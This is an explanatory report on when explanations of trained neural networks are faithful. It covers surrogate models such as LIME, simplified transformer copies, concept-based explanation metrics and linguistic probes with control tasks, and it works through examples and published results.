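# When Is an Explanation of a Trained Model More Than Another Trained Model?

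## What an explanation of a trained model is, and why training one raises a problem

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and its makers find good values for them by running an optimisation program on examples. They do not write down the steps by which the network should recognise a tumour or continue a sentence. An explanation of a trained network describes some or all of the steps it ended up with. Many methods do this by training a second model to imitate or describe the first. This is awkward because the second model is made in much the same way as the first.

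The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which are arranged in layers. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes the simplest design, in which a layer takes a list of numbers x and computes h = g(Wx + b). It multiplies the inputs by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple function g to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers in h, called the layer's activations, are the next layer's input, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

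Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far each output f(xᵢ) lies from the wanted answer yᵢ, and the program averages the scores over n examples:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

It then works out which small change to each weight would lower this average, makes the changes and repeats, a procedure called gradient descent. Most recipes add a penalty for complexity, but nothing in the formula refers to how the network arrives at f(x). Two sets of weights that make the same errors get the same average loss, even if they compute in entirely different ways.

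So a trained model is open to inspection but still hard to understand. Anyone with the file can read every weight, compute every activation and repeat any run exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such a person to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. That physicist might still be unable to explain why it rains.

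People want explanations for practical reasons. One is to predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that as long as nobody understands why a network works, nobody can tell which change in its inputs will make it stop working. Another is to repair the network. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may have picked up a shortcut that ignores the first sentence, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) counts finding such shortcuts among the main uses of explanation. People also want to know whether to rely on a particular output. A clinician, for example, may want to know if a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*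 (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a lender in the United States who turns down an applicant has to state the "principal reasons". The lender may have made that decision with a model it cannot interpret.

A wrong explanation does harm in all of these cases. The developer fixes the wrong thing, and the applicant gets a false reason. A wrong explanation can also look fine, since people sometimes trust a model more because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains.

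### Fidelity and faithfulness

In this report, the target is the trained model being explained, and the explanation procedure is the method that takes in the target, and perhaps some data, and returns an explanation. An explanation can match its target in two different ways. Fidelity is how closely the explanation's outputs agree with the target's on a given set of inputs. Faithfulness is the extent to which the explanation describes the computation the target uses to produce those outputs.

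The literature does not distinguish the two words consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats them as names for one property. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical applications, defines fidelity as the match in predictions, as this report does, whereas *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, which is nearly the opposite. When a paper reports a "high-fidelity explanation", readers have to check which of the two it measures.

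A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the target takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes 3·x1. In all the collected data, x1 and x2 are equal, perhaps because someone entered the same measurement in two columns. An analyst fits a formula to the target's outputs on these data and gets 3·x2.

| Input (x1, x2) | Target: 3·x1 | Explanation: 3·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
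| (5, 5) | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |

The explanation has perfect fidelity on the data, but it is wrong about which input the target uses, which was the only thing to explain. The error appears as soon as the two inputs stop varying together.

Better fitting would not have helped, because every formula a·x1 + b·x2 with a + b = 3 has zero error on these data. Preferring simple formulas would not identify the right one either, because 3·x1 and 3·x2 are equally simple, and the common penalty on squared coefficients selects 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, which is also wrong. Testing on fresh data from the same source would not distinguish the formulas, because x1 equals x2 there too.

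Learning theory gives a guarantee in this situation, and it is worth seeing what it covers. Take a finite set F of candidate formulas and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The "Occam's razor bound" in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every formula in F at once:

true risk ≤ average loss on the sample + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

When the target's outputs serve as the wanted answers, this bound becomes a guarantee of fidelity. With a thousand candidates, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only about 0.022. But "true risk" means expected loss over the distribution that supplied the examples. If that distribution never produces (1, 0), the bound does not limit the explanation's error on that input. Inputs unlike those used to fit or test the explanation are called off-distribution. People most want explanations for these inputs,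 since on familiar ones they can just run the target.

We can settle the matter by reading the weights or by intervening, which means changing an input, activation or weight and observing what follows. The target's weights are 3 on x1 and 0 on x2. If we start at (2, 2) and raise only x2 to 3, the target's output stays at 6 while the explanation's rises to 9, so the explanation is wrong.

Correlated columns are common in real data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and has no access to race. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation fitted to the model's predictions could match them fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

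Faithfulness is harder to define formally than fidelity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a good attempt by separating behavioural faithfulness (same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the intermediate values given by the explanation closely match the target's activations at each layer, for inputs from some data distribution D. This is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs, but it still depends on D. Suppose the target copies x1 into an activation h and then computes 3·h, while the explanation copies x2 into h and does the same. On data with x1 = x2, every intermediate value matches, so the explanation satisfies the definition even though it copies the wrong input. To rule this out, either D must contain inputs on which the two differ, or the definition must include interventions.

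Other measures work by deleting inputs, and they can rank the same explanations differently. Sufficiency is how far the target's score drops when only the inputs the explanation lists as important are kept (a small drop is good). Comprehensiveness is how far it drops when those inputs are removed (a large drop is good). Take a target with the score max(x1, x2)·(1 + x3)/2 and set all three inputs to 1, so that the score is 1. An explanation that lists only x1 has a sufficiency drop of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness drop of 0, because x2 keeps the maximum at 1 when x1 is removed. One that lists only x3 has drops of 1 and 0.5. The first explanation is therefore better on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness, though neither calculation contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three established measures, and they conclude that choosing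 a measure means deciding what the explanation is taken to claim.

All of this is separate from plausibility, the researchers' term for whether an explanation sounds right. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that produced the output.

### The requirement, strict and qualified

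The example suggests that an explanation should come from a procedure that is not itself a free-fitting learner. A free-fitting learner adjusts its parameters to reduce error on examples, and nothing else ties the result to how the target works. The target needed explaining because it does well on the data for reasons nobody knows. An explanation produced by a free-fitting learner agrees with the target on the data, also for reasons nobody knows. Rudin points out that, in practice, there are now two models to troubleshoot.

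*Explaining to humans* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, presents the worry as a dilemma. If deep learning produces the explainer, nobody will understand it, and the same worries will apply to it. If a person writes the explainer by hand, that person would seem to need to understand the target model already.

Neither half is quite right. A second model can be simple enough to read and still not explain the target, contrary to what the first half suggests. The formula 3·x2 is easy to read, but its only connection to the target is that the two agree on the data, and simplicity doesn't add another. As for the second half, a programmer who knows how linear models work in general can write a routine that prints the coefficients of any linear model, without knowing anything about the particular one it will be used on.

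That routine satisfies the strict form of the requirement, which allows no fitting, only a fixed rule, written in advance, that produces the explanation from the target. No parameters could have been fitted to wrong values, and anyone who doubts the result can examine the rule. But the strict form has drawbacks. A printout of a billion weights involves no fitting, yet it explains nothing. A fixed rule such as "name the input with the largest value" can also be unfaithful. And the strict form rejects any explanation found by fitting, even a correct one. If the fitting had happened to return 3·x1, and someone had confirmed it by changing each input separately, it would be odd to reject it.

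So fitting is allowed, provided something independent checks or constrains the result. "Independent" has to mean that the check could fail even though the fit succeeded. Changing x2 alone meets that condition, but testing on fresh data in which x1 = x2 does not.

A constraint acts earlier, by limiting which explanations the fitting can produce. In the example, one extra query to the target at (1, 0) adds the condition a = 3 to a + b = 3, which leaves only the right formula. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives a larger example. Different sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list, so matching the output reveals little about which algorithm is running. If two of them also had to have the same memory contents after every step, Olah reasons, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

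The qualified form is more sensible but much vaguer. Two queries are enough to determine a formula with two coefficients, but when a network has thousands of inputs that act in combination, nobody can try every change to them. An explanation that holds for every change tried may still fail on the next. How much checking is enough is a matter of degree, with no general answer.

### Where fitting can enter

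It also matters what the fitting produced. Fitting can enter an explanation procedure in three places, and each needs a different sort of check.

The fitted numbers can be the content of the explanation itself, as with 3·x2. The standard case is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to reproduce a target's outputs. The check has to test what the formula implies about the target, which a low error on the fitting data does not do.

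A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into text. The fitting happens during that training, before the verbalizer is given the activations it must explain. An instrument fitted in advance can still be trustworthy. A mercury thermometer's scale is set using known temperatures, and people trust it between the marks because they know on other grounds that mercury expands steadily with heat. We need similar independent knowledge to trust a verbalizer. Without it, the verbalizer may produce whatever text usually accompanied similar activations in its training.

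*The search for an explanation.* Fitting can also be used only to find a candidate explanation, which something else then accepts or rejects. Multiplication can check the claim that 8,051 is 83 × 97, even if the factors were guessed. Christiano hopes for something similar with networks, where gradient descent would find the explanations as it found the behaviour. In ARC's scheme, a separate algorithm would then use the explanation to compute a deductive estimate of the network's behaviour, meaning one worked out from the network's structure rather than generalised from sampled outputs.

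Even then, the check needs careful design. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that if the only test is whether the algorithm gets one number right, the "explanation" can just be that number. ARC therefore requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so many that a short explanation couldn't list all the answers.

Which of the three applies can depend on how people use the result. If a researcher tests a trained verbalizer's sentence about an activation by changing the activation, the verbalizer has only supplied a hypothesis, but if the researcher copies the sentence into a report untested, the verbalizer is the only support for it.

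## Simple models fitted to a complex model's outputs

Surrogate models are the clearest case of explaining a model by fitting another model to it. An analyst runs the complex model on a chosen set of inputs and records its outputs. The analyst then trains a readable model on these input-output pairs, such as a linear formula with few terms, a short list of if-then rules or a shallow decision tree, and reports how closely the two models agree. A global surrogate covers all the inputs the complex model will receive in use, while a local one covers only inputs close to a particular one.

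The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME breaks the input into pieces that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input with random pieces switched off, runs the target on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, in which copies close to the original count for more. Formally, the explanation of an input x is the model g, from some readable family G, that minimises

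L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the target and Ω(g) measures complexity, for instance by the depth of a tree. L is the local error, summed over the altered copies z:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The list z′ records which pieces of z are on. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original x grows. The analyst chooses the width σ. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear formulas with at most K coefficients, so their Ω is zero for formulas with up to K coefficients and infinite for longer ones.

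Suppose a target model scores film reviews from 0 (hostile) to 1 (favourable), and the review is "not bad". Deleting words gives only four versions, including the original and the empty text, so we can use each once. We halve a version's weight for each deleted word.

| Text | Weight | Target's score | Linear surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
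| bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The best linear formula is 0.1 + 0.5·not + 0.2·bad, with a local error of 0.09. If K is 1, the formula can include only one word. The error is 0.11 with "not" and 0.215 with "bad", so the shorter explanation is that the review scored well because of "not".

The longer formula has a positive coefficient for "bad". That sign is correct near the full phrase, where deleting "bad" cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.4, but wrong near the empty text, where adding "bad" cuts the score from 0.5 to 0.1. The target responds to the two words in combination, which a sum of separate contributions cannot represent. Readers get some warning from R², the share of the variation in the target's scores that the surrogate accounts for, which is only about 0.62 here. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a target can be too non-linear for any faithful linear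 explanation, even close to one input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. They also point out that the choice of pieces can rule out the right answer. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

LIME has one advantage over the fit that produced 3·x2 in the earlier example, because it changes the inputs separately. This simple form of intervention would have exposed the mistake. But the altered copies are often off-distribution for the target, since few photographs have grey patches. Kumar and Ahuja warn in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that a highly non-linear network behaves unpredictably on such inputs. They cite an attack in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide which features it relied on for ordinary ones.

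Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to noise from its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

LIME can still be useful for finding hypotheses. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This suggested that the classifier relied on irrelevant words, and word counts from the training data supported that suspicion without depending on the surrogate. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

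### A definition built on agreement

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, turn the idea behind LIME into a general definition. Let T be a model from some class of candidates and A a region of the input space. T approximates the target f on A if its error there is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate achieves:

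L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε

T is an explanation of f on A if its complexity Ω(T) is also at most a chosen limit κ. For a local explanation, A is a ball around one input; for a global one, it is the part of the input space that matters for the task. The paper's targets are networks trained on people's preferences among 100 recipes, and its surrogates are sets of logical rules that add up penalties to rank one dish above another.

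The definition is clear, but it has two weaknesses. First, the inequality compares T only with other candidates, so the best candidate passes even if they all fit badly. Fossemò and colleagues plainly intend high fidelity, and adding a fixed limit on the error would solve this problem. The second weakness is harder to repair, because the definition doesn't take into account how f computes its outputs. If A contains only points with x1 = x2, the formula 3·x2 counts as a perfect explanation of 3·x1.

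Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well the best linear surrogate g can do for a network f that predicts a number. The "linearity score" is the R² between them:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

A score near 1 means that a linear formula reproduces almost all the variation in the network's outputs. In a synthetic test, Eshbaugh trained a network on y = x·sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, but λ was −0.01. The best line satisfies the inequality above for the class of linear formulas, but the score shows that it reproduces almost none of the variation in the network's outputs.

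A surrogate can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes less accurately than a simple model trained on them directly. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, which indicates a close match, but the surrogate predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.87.

The size of that drop is odd. The network's squared error is 13% of the variance in costs. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits, tested on the same data they were fitted to, the surrogate could score 11 points below the direct model only if a linear formula could predict most of the network's error. Training would normally remove most of the error that a linear formula can predict, so part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or split the data.

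The result also doesn't show that the surrogate misdescribes the network, since predicting costs is different from predicting the network's outputs. But it matters to anyone who wants to know why the network predicts costs better than a simple model, because the surrogate leaves out 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network's advantage may come from that 8%.

Eshbaugh's last test used house prices in California. He trained on the middle 80% of the income range and tested on the lowest and highest tenths. In the lowest tenth, λ fell to 0.289. In the highest, it stayed at about 0.65, as in the middle, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. No one could have predicted from fidelity in the middle range at which end the surrogate would still match the network, or that the network would do badly at the top.

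### Simplified copies that stop matching

Another way to get a simpler model is to simplify the complex model itself. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers trained these networks on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Transformers can do this with attention, a step that compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key) and draws most heavily on the positions that match best.

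The researchers took the queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and found the few directions in which they varied most. They then made a copy of the network whose second layer used only those directions. Keeping only a few directions is a common way to make activations easy to plot and interpret.

The copy with four directions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A copy with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so someone who studied only the copy would have underestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues think the compression preserved coarse information, such as whether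 the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed on unfamiliar sequences.

A simplified copy can also err by outperforming the original. Another simplification put all the attention on the single best match. This change required no data, so a sample could not bias it. The copy agreed closely with the original on every test except deep nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied this copy would have been overconfident about the original.

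Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks that predicted the next character in Java code. Compressed copies agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference. The largest gap came from compressing an attention component that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. For repeated words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

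These were small networks, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Many researchers have since turned from such compressions to trained substitutes for a network's internal parts, but the problem remains. In image classification, Kumar and Ahuja find that most of the explanation methods they tested in 2026 use only images of a class to find its features. These methods make large errors when they are used to account for the network's scores on other images, which are off-distribution for them.

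### When the surrogate does the scoring

The methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested produce concept-based explanations. Such an explanation identifies directions in a network's activations that seem to correspond to recognisable things, such as wheels or windows, and assigns each an importance for each class. To check whether the explanation is faithful, researchers have to turn the directions and importances back into class scores, which they do with a surrogate model. The result therefore depends on the surrogate as well as the explanation, and a powerful surrogate can make the check unreliable.

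To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose quality they knew in advance. A perfect explanation took its directions and importances from the weights of the network's last layer. Another had the right directions but random importances, and the worst had random directions and random importances. A sound measure should rank them in that order.

Two older measures failed. One trains a small network of about a million parameters to predict the output from the explanation. In one version, this measure matched the target's top class on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 97.6% for the random one. Presumably the network had learned to recover the class from random directions, so the high score came from its training and not from the explanation. It is less clear why the measure did so badly with the perfect explanation. The other measure ignores importances, so the explanation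 with random importances got a perfect score.

Kumar and Ahuja replace these with a weighted sum that has no trained parameters. One of their error measures compares the probabilities for all classes and runs from 0 to 1. It gave 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when everything was random. They scored seven published methods on an object-recognition task, with five concepts per class, and the lowest error was 0.195. Three other methods matched the network's top class on about 99% of images but still had errors between 0.384 and 0.628, so high agreement on the top class did not mean low error.

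Such a simple surrogate works here because Kumar and Ahuja examine only the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum. Their surrogate therefore has the same form as the computation it stands for. Earlier layers are not linear in this way, and Kumar and Ahuja leave them to future work.

### Asking a language model for the surrogate

Language models can now write surrogates too. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks that predicted whether a patient would die within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. They asked it to explain what each network computed and to write a simple formula that reproduced that network's predictions. The formula could include linear terms, products of two inputs, and "hinges", which are flat up to some value and then rise.

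Liu and Yang simulated the patients, so they knew which relationships the data contained. In some groups of patients, they made the risk rise once a certain laboratory value passed 6, or only when two values were both high. In other groups, they planted no such relationship. They counted a planted relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network.

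In some runs, the prompt contained the weights and the model had no tools. In others, the model could run calculations and had either the weights and the network's predictions or the predictions alone. The no-tool rows below are for the default one-sentence instruction.

| What the model had | Weights in the network | Relationships recovered | R² between formula and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 | 0.41–0.89 |
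| Weights as text, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 | 0.33–0.92 |
| Weights as text, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 0.33–0.88 |
| Calculator with weights | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 | 0.92–0.98 |

With the calculator, Astra also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Without it, Astra could not carry out all the arithmetic for the larger networks, and its failures there followed a pattern. It calculated the network's slope at one middling patient and applied that slope to everyone, using a local surrogate as a global one. The slope was correct at that point, but the resulting formula contained effects that the network didn't have.

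Weight access made no measurable difference once the model could compute, so a hospital or regulator could run such an audit without the vendor's weight file. The result is less informative about explanation in the stricter sense, because Liu and Yang scored the formulas only on the networks' input-output behavior. A formula that also recovered a network's internal steps would have scored no higher for doing so. The networks were smooth functions of at most 20 inputs, and the model could query them at any point, so their predictions contained everything the scoring required.

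In another test, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra found the affected group in all six runs. An ordinary search script found it in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the script knowing what form the bias took, while Astra designed its own search. The networks were small, the patients were simulated, and there were only three runs per condition, so Astra might not do as well on a real clinical model.

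The formulas also reproduced the networks' errors. Some networks had learned interactions between laboratory values that did not exist in the simulated patients, and Astra reported them. This is correct for an explanation of the network, but a doctor who read these interactions as facts about the disease would be misled.

### Rationalization or idealization

Some critics think surrogates are the wrong kind of thing to explain a network. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. According to the objection, surrogates probably give no significant understanding of their target models, because they compute different functions from the targets and give different outputs on some inputs.

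Rudin's version of the criticism is stronger. According to Fleisher, Rudin and other critics suspect that a surrogate provides no explanation, only a story made up afterwards to fit the decision. One group of these critics calls the result "ersatz understanding", because people end up believing they understand the network better than they do. Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start wherever it predicts about as well as the network.

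Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, whose 2019 article Fleisher discusses, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They compare surrogates to scientific models and think the comparison gives reason to doubt that most surrogates provide understanding. They make an exception for the method they prefer, which gives counterfactuals, meaning changes to the input that would have produced a different decision.

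Fleisher accepts the comparison with science and draws the opposite conclusion. He grants that surrogates work differently from their targets and are sometimes wrong, but the same is true of many good scientific models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

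Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are useful in the same way as those in the ideal gas law. A linear formula is simple enough to grasp. Setting a feature's influence to zero can show that the feature makes no relevant difference, just as the gas law does by setting the forces between molecules to zero. And because LIME considers only small changes to the input, it picks out the dependencies that matter to, say, a loan applicant, who can perhaps raise her income a little but can't change everything about her finances.

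I think this defeats the objection as a general argument, because a model can differ from its target and still teach us something true about it. But physicists know where the gas law fails, as Fleisher notes, and we often lack that knowledge about a surrogate. The van der Waals equation adds terms for what the gas law leaves out. When physicists ignore the forces between molecules, they have independent grounds for believing that those forces hardly matter under the conditions in question.

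The formula 3·x2 also leaves something out, the only input the target uses, and its agreement with the data does not show whether the omission is harmless. Friedman and colleagues likewise could not tell whether their four-direction copy was a harmless simplification until they tried new bracket patterns. Calling a surrogate an idealization requires knowing which of its falsehoods matter, and for which inputs.

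Fleisher asks how we can know that a surrogate isn't a just-so story, and answers that we should judge it like any other scientific model, by its predictions and explanatory power. He concedes that many current uses may not meet that standard, since different methods can identify different features as the most important for the same decision. His reply is fair, but it means that each surrogate has to be justified separately. Tests that change inputs separately, or that go beyond the region where the surrogate was fitted, can begin to show where it fails.

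How much error is tolerable also depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for bugs can work with a rough surrogate, because a false lead only wastes some time. But if a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that her income was too low, Fleisher holds, it should be true that her income drove the decision.

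## Trained probes and fitted maps to an algorithm

A surrogate imitates a network's outputs, so it reveals little about the steps in between. Studying those steps requires looking at the activations, and two common ways of doing that also involve training. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. An alignment map is a function fitted to match the activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm.

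Suppose we want to know whether a language network represents parts of speech. We start with sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. We run the network on them without changing its weights, and record the list of activations, h, that it computes for each word at one layer. We then train a classifier to predict each label from h alone, and test it on new sentences. The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

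p(label | h) = softmax(A·h + b)

Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b. A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so it can also respond to combinations of activations.

Probes are often very accurate. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicted the correct part-of-speech tag, out of 45, for 97.2% of words. This accuracy could mean that the layer represents parts of speech, but the probe could also have learned the grammar itself from its nearly 40,000 labelled training sentences. It could have used the activations only to identify each word, and learned from the labels that "the" is a determiner and "walked" is usually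 a verb.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn on its own by giving it labels that have nothing to do with language. They draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and use it for every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

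| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

(The 4.2 presumably comes from unrounded accuracies.)

The probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the large multilayer ones memorise far more of the random tags. When one of those scores 97.3% on the real tags, we can't tell how much of the score reflects the activations. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorisation a good deal and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, switches off random units during training. It did not reliably help, and it lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity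 from 4.2 to 3.4.

A restricted probe can also miss information. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and the two-layer probe 93.9%, though their selectivities were only 6.6 and 1.9, respectively. Hewitt and Liang think some of ELMo's information about sentence structure is in a form that the simple probe cannot extract.

Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the raw words, so probes there may rely more on recognising the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), restating the method, notes that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell what the probe used. Low selectivity therefore does not show that a property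 is absent.

The control also has to test for the particular shortcut available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can still use position but nothing else about a state. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

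Performance on a control task depends partly on the activations, because the probe has to identify the word from them. Hewitt and Liang hold that only the probe itself can learn such a task, but their own figures imply that the same linear probe, on the same task, learned 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer and only 65.2% from its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a method that gives the language model the probing task as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although it had been the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about a random task.

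### Charging for the probe's effort

Random tags follow no rule, so a probe needs many parameters or many examples to learn them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as short a message as possible.

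If they shared a trained probe, each label would cost −log₂ p(label | h) bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 would cost one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 about 0.15 bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message has to pay for it too:

message length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Voita and Titov calculate the message length in two ways. The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message, and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. The online code doesn't send the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The message is shorter when the probe learns to predict the labels well from few examples.

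These are the results for ELMo with the online code, in thousands of bits. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Message, real tags | Message, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on context, which layer 0 lacks. But the message is still much longer for the random tags, because the probe has to learn them one word at a time. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, and accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

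Hewitt and Liang chose the probe's size by hand, but the variational code also makes this unnecessary by removing units that the probe doesn't need. For layer 1 of the model being probed, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. A probe on this network still got 95.7% of parts of speech right, against 97.8% for the trained network. The message lengths differed more clearly, at 294,000 bits for the random network and 192,000 for the trained one. Over seven language tasks, two layers and both codes, the trained network gave the shorter message in 27 of 28 comparisons. But the random layers also did much better than layer 0, which needed 462,000 bits. This is presumably because the random layers mix in information from neighbouring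 words. So a probe can read a property from untrained layers.

### The case for the strongest probe

Everyone so far has tried to stop the probe from doing too much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the strongest probe they can find. If the aim is to learn how much information activations carry about a property, they say, the natural measure is mutual information:

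I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activations, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody knows H(T | R), but a probe's expected loss can never be lower than it. The excess is the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − expected loss of the probe

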